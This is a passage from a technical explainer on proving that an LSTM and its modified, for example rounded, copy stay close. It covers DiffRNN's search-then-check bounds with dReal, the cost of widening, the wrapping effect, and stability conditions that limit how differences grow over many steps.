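Suppose the forget gate's pre-activation $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and its difference $d_x$ in $[0, 0.02]$, while the old cell state $y$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and its difference $d_y$ in $[-0.01, 0.01]$.

If we bound each network separately, the original's gate is at most $\sigma(1) \approx 0.7311$, so its product with the old cell state lies within $\pm 0.3655$. The copy's gate is at most $\sigma(1.02) \approx 0.7350$ and its old cell state lies within $\pm 0.51$, so its product lies within $\pm 0.3748$. Subtracting the two ranges bounds the difference between the products to about $\pm 0.74$.

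For the direct bound, set $d_y = 0.01$ to find the maximum. If $y = 0.5$, then $y + d_y$ is positive, so $d_x$ should be 0.02. The function that remains increases with $x$ over the whole of $[0, 1]$, and at $x = 1$ it equals

$$(0.7350 - 0.7311) \times 0.5 + 0.7350 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0020 + 0.0073 = 0.0093.$$

The other end, $y = -0.5$, gives only 0.0073. Reversing the signs of both $y$ and $d_y$ reverses the sign of $P$, and both ranges are symmetric about 0, so the minimum is $-0.0093$. The direct bound is $\pm 0.0093$, about 80 times narrower than the one from separate ranges.

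Most of the 0.0093 comes from the difference that was already in the old cell state. The changed gate adds about a fifth.

### Searching with differential evolution

DiffRNN finds such extremes with differential evolution, a method for minimising or maximising a function without using its slope. Mohammadinejad and colleagues say only that they use an off-the-shelf Python implementation. A common one is SciPy's *differential_evolution*, whose documentation describes the following steps. It starts with a set of candidate points spread over the allowed box, 45 by default for three variables. It creates a new point by taking the best point so far and adding a multiple of the difference between two other points chosen at random. It then mixes the new point's coordinates with those of an existing candidate, and replaces that candidate if the result scores better. The search stops when the candidates'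 scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

In the forget-part example, suppose the best point so far is $(x, d_x, y) = (0.9, 0.015, 0.4)$, where $P \approx 0.0084$. Two random candidates are $(0.7, 0.018, 0.45)$ and $(0.5, 0.010, 0.25)$. Half their difference is $(0.1, 0.004, 0.1)$, and adding it to the best point gives $(1.0, 0.019, 0.5)$. If the method keeps all three new coordinates, it reaches $P \approx 0.0092$, already close to the true maximum of 0.0093.

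A proof needs a bound that is at least as large as the maximum, but the search returns the value of $P$ at a particular point, which, apart from rounding, can't exceed the maximum and may fall short of it. If the search stopped at 0.0092 and DiffRNN used that as an upper bound, the bound would be false, since the corner $(1, 0.02, 0.5)$ gives 0.0093. Later steps would then use an interval that omits some real differences. The error could be much larger if the search settled on the wrong peak. SciPy's documentation describes the method as stochastic, and its advice on settings is meant only to improve the chances of finding a global minimum.

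### What dReal's two answers guarantee

DiffRNN therefore checks each candidate bound with dReal, a solver for real-number formulas that can include nonlinear functions such as exponentials. To check an upper bound $B$ on the forget part, DiffRNN uses dReal to search the box for a point where $P > B$. If no such point exists, $B$ is a sound bound.

The solver returns either "unsat" or "delta-sat". "Unsat" means that no point satisfies the formula, and according to dReal's website this answer is exact. "Delta-sat" is weaker. The delta in the name is a numerical tolerance, unrelated to the differences between the two networks, so call it $\tau$ here. By the definition in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013), the solver may relax a condition $t > 0$ to $t > -\tau$. For the bound check, "delta-sat" therefore means only that some point satisfies

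$$P > B - \tau.$$

This tolerance makes it possible to guarantee an answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) explain in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that no algorithm can decide every exact formula of this kind once the sine function is allowed. They prove that the relaxed problem is decidable for a wide range of functions, including exponential and trigonometric ones, as long as every variable has a bounded range.

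They also analyse how such a solver works. It computes an interval that contains every value the function can take on a box. If the interval rules out a solution, the solver discards the box. Otherwise it narrows the box or cuts it in two and repeats. When every box is gone, the answer is "unsat", which is reliable because the solver never discards a point that satisfies the formula. If a box remains once it has become very small, the answer is "delta-sat".

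The surviving box need not contain a real violation. Take the small box near the corner of the example with $x$ in $[0.99, 1]$, $d_x$ in $[0.019, 0.02]$ and $y$ in $[0.49, 0.5]$. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on $P$ of

$$0.7350 \times 0.51 - 0.7291 \times 0.49 \approx 0.0176,$$

although the true maximum is 0.0093. This is the same loss as in the $5x - 4x$ example, now inside the solver, and further cutting reduces it. But right at the maximum there is no room for any slack at all.

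If $M$ is the true maximum, three cases are possible. The numbers are for the forget-part example with $\tau = 0.001$, which is dReal's default:

| Candidate bound $B$ | In the example | Answers the solver may return |
|---|---|---|
| Below $M$ | below 0.0093 | "delta-sat" only |
| From $M$ up to $M + \tau$ | 0.0093 to 0.0103 | either |
| $M + \tau$ or more | 0.0103 or more | "unsat" only |

The first row makes the method sound, because a false bound can never pass. The middle row is a problem because Gao and colleagues explicitly allow either answer when the exact formula is false but its relaxed version is true. This happens when the search has found the maximum exactly, so a perfect search result can fail the check.

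An "unsat" answer proves the bound only for the ranges that DiffRNN gave the solver, so the whole proof depends on those ranges being correct. Mohammadinejad and colleagues note that POPQORN's method is sound in theory but susceptible to numerical precision problems, and they also checked its bounds with dReal.

### The cost of widening by 0.01

When a check returns "delta-sat", DiffRNN widens the bound, adding 0.01 to an upper bound or subtracting 0.01 from a lower one, and repeats the check until dReal returns "unsat". At the default tolerance, one widening is enough if the search came within 0.009 of the true extreme. Mohammadinejad and colleagues don't state which tolerance they used or how often their bounds needed widening.

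In the example, one widening on each side turns $\pm 0.0093$ into $\pm 0.0193$, more than doubling the width. An increase of 0.001 would have been enough to guarantee "unsat". DiffRNN can't determine why the check failed, because it uses only the solver's yes-or-no answer. The solver also returns the small region where it stopped, so a more careful algorithm could evaluate $P$ there. A value above $B$ would show that the search for the maximum had missed it, and the algorithm could restart the search from that point.

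The fixed step matters most when the real differences are tiny. If two LSTMs are identical, every difference is 0 and the search returns 0, but the relaxed condition $0 > -0.001$ is true. The solver can therefore return "delta-sat", and DiffRNN would then report a bound of 0.01 on a difference that is always 0. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the solver simplifies the formula. The exact zero derived earlier for simple recurrent networks doesn't necessarily hold for LSTMs, because it relied on the 12-case rule, which involves no solver.

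*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022), a later tool by two of DiffRNN's developers, uses dReal with much smaller margins. It generates linear relaxations for the curved functions of a single network. It also searches first and checks afterwards, but it adds a small margin before the first check because the solver requires one. This margin is twice the tolerance plus $10^{-6}$, which comes to $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ at the tolerance of $10^{-7}$ that *LinSyn* uses. Any later increase adds another $10^{-6}$. The initial margin would widen the $\pm 0.0093$ bound by about 0.01%.

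Paulsen and Wang note that a smaller tolerance generally makes verification take longer. They report that the whole process typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds. But the LSTM functions they bound have only two variables, while DiffRNN's have three even after it fixes $d_y$, so bounding differences may not be as fast.

A single procedure could also do both the search and the proof. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends this type of solver to formulas such as "there is a $B$ that the function does not exceed anywhere in the box", and applies it to global optimisation. The procedure still works to a numerical tolerance, but it would not need DiffRNN's fixed step.

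### From the cell state to the hidden state

To continue the example through a full step, we assume the input and output gates have the same pre-activation and difference ranges as the forget gate. For the cell gate, we assume a pre-activation in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and a difference in $[-0.01, 0.01]$.

The input part reaches its maximum of about 0.0079 at $x = 1$, $d_x = 0.02$ and $y \approx 0.27$. That value of $y$ is inside its range, so checking only the corners of the box would miss the maximum. At $y = 0.5$ the input part falls to 0.0076. A larger $y$ makes the change in the input gate matter more, but it also moves $\tanh$ to a flatter part of its curve, where the difference $d_y$ has less effect.

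Adding the two parts gives

$$\delta^c(t) \in [-0.0093, 0.0093] + [-0.0079, 0.0079] \approx [-0.0172, 0.0172].$$

This interval becomes the range of $d_y$ for the hidden state. The new cell state of the original network lies within $\pm 0.70$, which gives the range of $y$. DiffRNN then repeats the search and the check on $Q$. Without any widening, the resulting interval for the hidden-state difference is about $\pm 0.0129$.

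If every check needs one widening, the result is quite different. For comparison, the table also includes a method that needs less computation. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the two terms of the rearranged formula for $P$ separately. These terms are $(\sigma(x+d_x) - \sigma(x))\,y$ and $\sigma(x+d_x)\,d_y$ for the forget part, and the matching terms with $\tanh$ for the other two parts.

| Method | Forget part | Input part | Cell state | Hidden state |
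|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | ±0.740 | ±0.683 | ±1.424 | ±0.897 |
| Two terms, one at a time | ±0.0098 | ±0.0097 | ±0.0195 | ±0.0174 |
| Exact extremes, no widening | ±0.0093 | ±0.0079 | ±0.0172 | ±0.0129 |
| Exact extremes, one widening each | ±0.0193 | ±0.0179 | ±0.0372 | ±0.0374 |

Widening each bound once makes the final interval 2.9 times as wide, partly because the widened cell-state interval is used to calculate the hidden-state interval, which is then widened too. The less computationally intensive method uses no search or solver, yet its hidden-state interval is less than half as wide as the widened one. It can lose more precision when the ranges are broad, because it lets the two terms reach their extremes at different points. An algorithm could compute both bounds and keep the tighter one with little extra computation.

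All the direct methods are far better than separate ranges here, even with the widening. But each memory entry requires six searches per step, to find the maximum and minimum of the forget part, the input part and the hidden state. An LSTM with 64 memory entries needs 1,152 searches over three steps, each followed by at least one call to dReal. Any unneeded width in the hidden state then enters all four gates at the next step.

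### What is lost when the two parts share inputs

The sum for the cell state assumes that the forget part and the input part can reach their extremes on the same input. Often they can't, because all the gates at a step depend on the same $\mathbf{x}(t)$ and the same hidden state.

Here is an artificial case in which the two parts almost cancel. Let one input value $u$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let the original's forget and input gates both equal $\sigma(0.5u)$. In the copy, the forget gate's weight has become 0.52 and the input gate's weight 0.48. The old cell state is 0.5 in both networks, and so is the cell gate's output. The difference in the new cell state is then

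$$\delta^c = 0.5\,\big[\sigma(0.52u) - \sigma(0.5u)\big] + 0.5\,\big[\sigma(0.48u) - \sigma(0.5u)\big].$$

For positive $u$, the copy keeps slightly more of the old memory and adds slightly less new content, and the two changes are almost equal in size. For negative $u$, both changes reverse. The true difference never exceeds 0.000012 in size.

DiffRNN bounds each part separately. In each part, the pre-activation lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and its difference lies in $[-0.02, 0.02]$, which gives a bound of $\pm 0.0025$. These bounds add up to $\pm 0.0050$, which is more than 400 times too wide, before any widening.

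Splitting the bound into two parts does not loosen it. The forget part and the input part have no variables in common, so if each variable may take any value in its own range, the maximum of the sum is the sum of the two maxima. A single search over all eight variables would therefore give the same answer. The looseness comes from the ranges, which constrain both pre-activation differences to $[-0.02, 0.02]$ but omit the fact that one is $0.02u$ and the other is $-0.02u$.

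Paulsen and Wang describe a similar loss within a single network, using the swish function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, for $x$ in $[-1.5, 5.5]$. An existing tool first encloses $\sigma(x)$ between two lines and then bounds its product with $x$. By the second step, some of the information that both factors depend on the same $x$ has been lost. The tool's lower line for the product falls to $-1.32$ at $x = 5.5$, where the true value is about 5.48. Bounding the function as a whole gives a much tighter lower line.

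The same approach brought no gain on a standard LSTM, where Paulsen and Wang's tool certified 91% of test inputs as robust and the existing tool 93%. They attribute this to the two factors in an LSTM product, such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, having separate variables. The variables are separate within each product taken alone, but both pre-activations depend on the same inputs and hidden state. To use this shared dependence when comparing two LSTMs, a method has to express the differences in terms of the shared inputs. DiffRNN keeps symbolic bounds only for the original network's values and stores every difference as a plain interval.

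## The same LSTM over many steps: why differences accumulate

In the single-step example, the two networks' hidden states differed by up to 0.0129 after the step. At the next step, this difference enters all four gates, and the copy applies its changed weights again. The difference after many steps depends on how much of the old difference survives each step and how much new difference each step adds.

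### A recurrence for the difference

Splitting the forget part into two terms, as before, gives the difference between the new cell states of one memory entry:

$$\delta^c(t) = f'(t)\,\delta^c(t-1) + \delta^f(t)\,c(t-1) + \big[i'(t)g'(t) - i(t)g(t)\big].$$

Here $\delta^f(t)$ is the difference between the two forget gates themselves, not between their pre-activations. The same rearrangement works for the hidden state:

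$$\delta^h(t) = o'(t)\big[\tanh(c'(t)) - \tanh(c(t))\big] + \delta^o(t)\tanh(c(t)).$$

Both formulas are exact. In the cell-state formula, $f'(t)\,\delta^c(t-1)$ is the difference carried in memory, and a forget gate of 0.9 in the copy keeps 90% of it. The term $\delta^f(t)\,c(t-1)$ is the effect of the forget-gate difference on old memory. It can appear even if the two cell states were equal one step earlier, and it grows with the cell state. A forget-gate difference of 0.001 adds 0.001 when the cell state is 1 and 0.01 when it is 10. The bracket is the difference in newly written content, which equals $i'(t)\,\delta^g(t) + \delta^i(t)\,g(t)$.

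As in a simple recurrent network, the difference between two matched gates' pre-activations has two parts. One is inherited from the previous step, and for the forget gate it is $W'_{fh}\,\delta^h(t-1)$. The other is caused by the changed weights, such as weights that have been rounded, and it arises again at every step because those weights are applied to a new hidden state and a new input.

### Growth factors below, at and above 1

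Let $e(t)$ be a bound on the size of the state differences at step $t$. Suppose that each step multiplies the old bound by at most $\rho$ and adds at most $\eta$. Both networks start from the same state, so

$$e(t) \le \rho\,e(t-1) + \eta, \qquad e(0) = 0.$$

The first steps give $e(1) \le \eta$, then $e(2) \le \eta + \rho\eta$, then $e(3) \le \eta + \rho\eta + \rho^2\eta$. After $T$ steps the bound is a geometric sum:

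$$e(T) \le \eta\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{T-1}) = \begin{cases} \eta\,\dfrac{1-\rho^T}{1-\rho} & \text{if } \rho \ne 1,\\[2mm] \eta\,T & \text{if } \rho = 1.\end{cases}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and 100 steps, a small change in $\rho$ makes an enormous difference:

| Growth factor $\rho$ | Bound after 100 steps | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.01 | stays below 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | rises by 0.001 per step |
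| 1.1 | about 138 | rises by about 10% per step |

For $\rho = 0.9$, the bound never exceeds $\eta/(1-\rho) = 0.01$, and it reaches 90% of that value in 22 steps. For $\rho = 1.1$, smaller weight changes help little, because making $\eta$ ten times smaller delays the growth by only about 24 steps.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, prove the case with $\rho$ below 1 for recurrent networks in general. They call a network stable if one step on the same input always brings two states closer together, by at least a fixed factor $\lambda < 1$. Two stable networks with weights $w$ and $w'$, run on the same inputs from the same start, then satisfy

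$$\|h_t(w) - h_t(w')\| \le \frac{L_w\,\|w - w'\|}{1-\lambda},$$

where $L_w$ limits how far a change in the weights can move the state in a single step. The proof compares both networks with an intermediate value, namely what the copy would compute from the original's old state. The distance from the copy's actual state to this value shrinks by $\lambda$, and the remaining distance is at most $L_w\|w - w'\|$. The lemma assumes that both networks are stable, but the argument only uses the stability of the copy.

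### A one-unit LSTM

An old difference carries forward both directly through the cell state and indirectly through the hidden state and the gates. To find $\rho$ for an LSTM, we combine these two paths, and a single memory unit is enough to show how they interact. Let all four recurrent weights in the copy be 0.1, and suppose we know only that the input and output gates are at most 1. Both networks' forget gates are at most $F$. Rounding does not change the output gate's weights, but it changes the other weights enough to add at most 0.001 to the cell-state difference per step.

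The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4 and that of $\tanh$ at most 1. A hidden-state difference therefore changes each sigmoid gate by at most 0.025 times its own size, and the cell gate by at most 0.1 times. If $E_c$ and $E_h$ bound the two state differences and $C$ bounds the original's cell state, the recurrence becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
E_c(t) &= F\,E_c(t-1) + (0.025\,C + 0.1 + 0.025)\,E_h(t-1) + 0.001,\\
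E_h(t) &= E_c(t) + 0.025\,E_h(t-1).
\end{aligned}$$

The added 0.001 carries over to the hidden state through $E_c(t)$, so each state bound gains 0.001 per step. Miller and Hardt give $C = 1/(1-F)$. Each step keeps at most a fraction $F$ of the old cell state and adds at most 1, so a cell state that starts at zero never exceeds this value.

With $F = 0.5$, the cell state is at most 2 and the recurrence in matrix form is

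$$\begin{pmatrix}E_c(t)\\E_h(t)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.175\\ 0.5 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}E_c(t-1)\\E_h(t-1)\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.001\\0.001\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's largest eigenvalue, about 0.68, is the long-run growth factor of the pair of bounds. Setting the old and new bounds equal gives their final values, 0.0031 for the cell state and 0.0032 for the hidden state.

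With $F = 0.9$, the cell state may reach 10. The matrix rows become $(0.9,\ 0.375)$ and $(0.9,\ 0.4)$, and the growth factor rises to about 1.28.

| Step | Bound on $\lvert\delta^h\rvert$, $F = 0.5$ | Bound on $\lvert\delta^h\rvert$, $F = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0088 |
| 10 | 0.0031 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.0032 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.0032 | 1.80 |
| 26 | 0.0032 | 2.31 |

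A hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, so two hidden states can differ by at most 2. At step 26 the bound for $F = 0.9$ exceeds 2 and so gives no further information.

The growth factor reaches 1 when $F$ is about 0.76. A larger $F$ raises the factor in two ways. The cell state keeps more of the old difference, and it also becomes larger, which amplifies the effect of each gate difference. Proving that the cell state stays below 2 even with $F = 0.9$ would reduce the factor from 1.28 to 1.08. A tight range for the original network's own states therefore matters more in an LSTM than in a simple recurrent network.

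DiffRNN finds the extremes of each product, so its bound for a single step can be tighter than one based on maximum slopes. But when dReal rejects a bound, DiffRNN widens it by 0.01, which adds directly to $\eta$. If each of the three bounds per step needs one widening, the cell-state bound gains another 0.02 per step, and the hidden-state bound gains 0.01 on top of the increase from the cell state. In this example, the final hidden-state bound for $F = 0.5$ then rises from 0.0032 to 0.083. For $F = 0.9$, the bound passes 2 after 13 steps instead of 26.

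### Real divergence and slack

A growing bound doesn't show that the difference between the networks grows, though sometimes it does. One example is a one-unit LSTM whose biases hold the input and output gates close enough to 1 to treat them as 1, and the forget gate at 0.5. The cell gate computes $\tanh(h(t-1) + w\,x(t))$, where $w$ is 0.001 in the original and is rounded to 0 in the copy. The input is 1 at the first step and 0 from then on.

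The copy's cell state stays at exactly 0, while the original's starts at 0.001. As long as the original's cell state is small, each step multiplies it by about 1.5, because the forget gate keeps half of it and the cell gate adds roughly its full value. The hidden states are 0.04 apart after 10 steps and 0.80 apart after 20, and the gap levels off at about 0.89. If the network outputs its hidden state, no sound method could prove ε-equivalence at step 20 with ε = 0.5, because the outputs differ by more than that.

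The growth in the earlier example with $F = 0.9$ looks similar, but it arises because the recurrence combines two worst cases that no input sequence can produce at the same step. The factor of 1.28 assumes a cell state of 10, where a forget-gate difference has the most effect, and a $\tanh$ slope of 1, which passes the full cell-state difference to the hidden state. The slope is 1 only when the cell state is 0, and at 10 it is below 0.00000001. If the inputs hold the cell state near 10, almost no difference reaches the hidden state, so the feedback through the gates stops and the cell-state difference levels off at no more than $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$. If the inputs hold it near 0, the forget-gate term vanishes and the factor is at most about 1, so the bound after 26 steps is about 0.026 rather than 2.31.

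For networks too large to analyse by hand, we can check how loose a proved bound might be by searching for an input sequence that pushes the outputs as far apart as possible. The true maximum difference is at least as large as the one found, so the gap between that difference and the bound is the most that could be slack. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, use this comparison to judge bounds on a single network's sensitivity. They search both by drawing ten million random pairs of inputs and by adjusting inputs step by step in the direction that increases the sensitivity. Random drawing found consistently lower values, and the gap between the two methods grew as the sequences got longer. So if random testing doesn't find divergence, that is weak evidence that a wide bound is mostly slack.

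Miller and Hardt ran a similar search on LSTMs trained to predict characters or words, whose weights did not satisfy their stability conditions. Using input sequences from the data, they looked for pairs of memory states that would stay as far apart as possible. The pairs they found were closer together after about 80 consecutive steps in the character model and about 100 in the word model. This isn't a proof, since the search may have missed a worse pair and used only inputs from the data. But it suggests that differences between memory states can shrink in trained LSTMs on ordinary inputs even when a general worst-case condition fails.

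But a difference that fades over 80 steps can still grow during the first 10. Miller and Hardt also trained music models on sequences cut to various lengths. Models trained on short sequences had a one-step factor of about 3.5, compared with about 1.5 for those trained on longer ones, and the more unstable models predicted the music better. A network trained only on short sequences may have little need to learn to forget.

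### The wrapping effect

Even when the bound for each step is exact, the bounds over many steps can be far too wide. DiffRNN stores differences as plain intervals, which don't record how the differences depend on the inputs and on earlier differences. The next step then has to enclose combinations of values that no input produces, which adds slack every time. This is called the wrapping effect in interval analysis, because each step wraps the set of possible values in a new box.

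It can happen without any curved functions and without any new difference. Suppose two units pass on their differences $d_1$ and $d_2$ by

$$\begin{aligned}
d_1(t) &= 0.636\,d_1(t-1) - 0.636\,d_2(t-1),\\
d_2(t) &= 0.636\,d_1(t-1) + 0.636\,d_2(t-1).
\end{aligned}$$

If we plot $(d_1, d_2)$ as a point in the plane, each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin and brings it 10% closer, so all differences shrink toward zero. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ both start in $[-0.001, 0.001]$, the exact range of each after one step is $[-0.00127, 0.00127]$.

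At the second step, interval arithmetic again adds the two widths and gives $[-0.00162, 0.00162]$. But substituting the first step into the second gives

$$d_1(2) = 0.636^2\,\big[(d_1(0) - d_2(0)) - (d_1(0) + d_2(0))\big] = -0.81\,d_2(0).$$

The two copies of $d_1(0)$ cancel, so the true range is $[-0.00081, 0.00081]$, half as wide. The intervals can't reproduce this cancellation because they no longer record that $d_1(1)$ and $d_2(1)$ both came from $d_1(0)$.

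The loss doubles every two steps. After 20 steps the true differences are at most 0.00012, but the intervals allow 0.12, which is 1,024 times as much.

The same loss can occur at many points in an LSTM. Each hidden-state difference feeds all four gates of every memory entry, and a cell-state difference reaches the next step both directly and through the hidden state. DiffRNN treats these contributions as if they could all take their worst values independently. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report that the difference intervals on their digit LSTMs begin to loosen after two steps.

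The size of the loss depends on the shape the analysis uses to enclose the differences. In the rotating example, a circle would have avoided the loss, because a point inside a circle of radius $r$ moves to a point inside a circle of radius $0.9r$. The growth factor is then 0.9, compared with 1.27 for boxes. A method could also keep $d_1$ and $d_2$ as expressions in the starting values, which would retain the cancellation but would have to handle the LSTM's curved functions and products.

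### Stability conditions for LSTMs

Control engineers have studied a closely related problem. They use LSTMs to predict how a machine or chemical process will respond, and they want errors in the network's starting memory to fade. The property they look for is incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS. It concerns two runs of the same network with states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

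$$\|s_1(t) - s_2(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|s_1(0) - s_2(0)\|,\, t\big) + \gamma\big(\max_k \|x_1(k) - x_2(k)\|\big).$$

The function $\beta$ falls to 0 as $t$ grows, so the starting states eventually stop mattering. The function $\gamma$ limits the effect of differences between the inputs and is 0 if the inputs are equal.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, derive a condition on an LSTM's weights that guarantees δISS. They split the difference between two cell states into the same kinds of terms as the recurrence above. Let $F$, $I$, $G$ and $O$ be the largest possible sizes of the forget, input, cell and output gates over a bounded set of inputs. The largest possible cell state is then $C = IG/(1-F)$. Taking lengths of vectors gives the matrix

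$$A = \begin{pmatrix} F & \alpha\\ OF & O\alpha + \tfrac14\tanh(C)\,\|W_{oh}\|\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14 C\,\|W_{fh}\| + I\,\|W_{gh}\| + \tfrac14 G\,\|W_{ih}\|,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. If all eigenvalues of $A$ are smaller than 1 in size, the LSTM is δISS. The one-unit example used this same matrix with $I$, $G$, $O$ and $\tanh(C)$ all replaced by their upper limit of 1, so the condition holds there for $F = 0.5$ and fails for $F = 0.9$.

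The matrix is always 2 × 2, however many units the LSTM has, so the check takes almost no time. It also applies to sequences of any length. But it tracks only two numbers, the total lengths of the cell-state and hidden-state differences, not which units differ or in which direction.

Terzi and colleagues trained an LSTM with seven units to predict the acidity in a simulated chemical reactor, with a penalty for violating the condition. The network scored 96.5% for fit on an independent test sequence, where 100% is a perfect fit. Its forget gate is at most 0.82 and its growth factor is 0.95. The recurrent weight matrices of the forget, input and output gates have a size of 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the cell gate. The previous hidden state therefore hardly affects these three gates, which removes most of the feedback that made the one-unit bound grow.

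If a change to this network's weights added at most 0.001 to each of the two lengths at each step, the recurrence would limit the cell-state difference to about 0.022 and the hidden-state difference to about 0.014. Because the network meets the condition, these limits would hold even after thousands of steps. The example is hypothetical, as Terzi and colleagues did not compare two versions of the network.

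The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it, such as one with a factor of 1.28, may still be stable. One reason a stable network can fail is that the gate limits assume a hidden state as large as 1, which the network may never reach. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, use the gate limits to find a smaller limit on the hidden state, then use that to find smaller gate limits, and so on.

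For example, suppose that in a one-unit LSTM, inputs and biases contribute up to 0.75 to the size of each pre-activation, and the recurrent weights are 0.25. With a hidden state of at most 1, every pre-activation is at most 1, the gates $F$, $I$ and $O$ are at most 0.731, and the cell state is at most 2.07. The growth factor is then 1.011, so the condition just fails. But an output gate of at most 0.731 and a cell state of at most 2.07 limit the hidden state to 0.708. Recomputing the limits from this value, and repeating until they settle, lowers the cell state limit to 1.82 and the growth factor to 0.972, which proves that the same network is stable.

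The refined limits hold if the starting state lies within them. Yoshihara and colleagues point out that LSTMs usually start with an empty memory, which satisfies this condition. Their result also covers LSTMs with several layers. So do the conditions in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023), which engineers can also enforce during training.

Yoshihara and colleagues also calculate how long an LSTM needs to recover from a temporary disturbance. They define recovery time as the number of steps from when two input sequences become equal again until the outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other. This doesn't apply directly to an LSTM and its modified copy, because their weights remain different and add a new difference at every step. The distance between their outputs can stay bounded without ever reaching zero. The decay formula is still useful for calculating how much of an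 early difference remains at a later step.

*Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a condition for ordinary input-to-state stability, which limits the size of one network's state rather than the distance between two runs. Such a condition could supply the cell-state limit $C$, but it doesn't show that differences shrink.

### What it costs to require stability

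Miller and Hardt's own conditions for LSTMs limit the size of each recurrent weight matrix, measured as its largest row sum of absolute values. If the forget gate is at most $F$, the input and output gates' matrices must have sizes below $1-F$, the cell gate's at most $(1-F)/4$, and the forget gate's below $(1-F)^2$. For $F = 0.5$, these limits are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25, and the one-unit network's weights of 0.1 satisfy all of them. For $F = 0.9$, the limits fall to 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01, and the same weights violate all of them.

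Because these conditions limit the largest single difference rather than a total length, they match the form of an ε-equivalence claim more closely. The proof also gives a simple growth factor. For the one-unit network with $F = 0.5$ it is

$$0.5 + \tfrac14(0.1 + 2 \times 0.1 + 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.7,$$

which limits both state differences to $0.001/0.3 \approx 0.0033$, almost the same as the 0.0032 from the matrix.

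Ordinary training doesn't produce networks that satisfy the conditions. Miller and Hardt trained LSTMs without constraints on four tasks, and all four were unstable by their definition. They then retrained them while shrinking the weights after each update to satisfy the conditions:

| Task and measure | Unconstrained LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting chorale notes (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 |
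| Labelling words in travel queries (F1, higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity, lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The stable networks did well on music and travel queries but clearly worse on language. Miller and Hardt leave open how much of the gap comes from their restrictive conditions and how much from stability itself. A network in which every difference shrinks at a fixed rate also loses information about old inputs, which LSTMs were designed largely to retain. So we can't expect an arbitrary trained LSTM to have a growth factor below 1. Someone who plans to compress a network and wants a proof could train it with this condition as a constraint, then check whether the accuracy is still acceptable.

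### Adding the changed weights

δISS compares two runs with the same weights, so by itself it can't prove anything about a modified copy. To fill the gap, we compute the $\eta$ terms, which the stability papers on δISS don't need. Suppose the changed weights alter each gate's pre-activation by at most $p$ when the copy receives the original's hidden state and input. Using the maximum slopes again, and assuming only that the gates are at most 1, the new differences per step are at most

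$$\eta_c = p\left(\tfrac14 C + 1 + \tfrac14\right), \qquad \eta_h = \eta_c + \tfrac14 p.$$

The last $\tfrac14 p$ is for the output gate, whose weights may now change too. In this combined analysis, the recurrent weights in $A$ must come from the copy, and the limits $F$, $I$ and $O$ must hold for the copy, while $G$ and $C$ must hold for the original's cell gate and cell state. Using limits that are valid for both networks avoids mistakes.

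For the one-unit LSTM with $F = 0.5$, suppose rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. Each gate has one recurrent weight and one input weight, and both the hidden state and the input lie between −1 and 1, so $p = 0.01$. With $C = 2$, this gives $\eta_c = 0.0175$ and $\eta_h = 0.02$. The hidden states then stay within 0.06 of each other for sequences of any length. This calculation is a complete proof and requires no search or solver. With $C = 10$, the same rounding would add $\eta_c = 0.0375$ per step, and the growth factor would also be above 1.

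Another approach avoids step-by-step accumulation by analysing the whole sequence at once. Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its inputs and starting state that caused it. They unroll the recurrent network into a feed-forward network with one layer per step, then solve a single convex optimisation problem that includes all the layers. The problem keeps the linear relations between successive steps, so the method doesn't have to enclose the differences in a new box after each step.

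They tested the method on 100 networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For sequences of length 1, the proved constant was on average less than 1% above the largest value their search found. The gap grew with sequence length, then levelled off at about 30% up to 100 steps. That is far better than exponential growth, although the comparison somewhat favours the method because training had pushed the networks towards stability. Restricting the inputs to their known range, which gives the $\tanh$ functions tighter slope limits, improved the bounds by only about 1%.

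These were simple recurrent networks with $\tanh$ neurons, not LSTMs. The optimisation relies on each neuron applying a function with limited slope to a single weighted sum. An LSTM's products of gates and states don't have this form, so extending the method to LSTMs would require new constraints for these products.

Even for a simple recurrent network, the method needs an adjustment before it can compare two sets of weights. We can treat the original as the copy with an extra input at each step,

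$$d(t) = (W_{hh} - W'_{hh})\,h(t-1) + (W_{hx} - W'_{hx})\,x(t),$$

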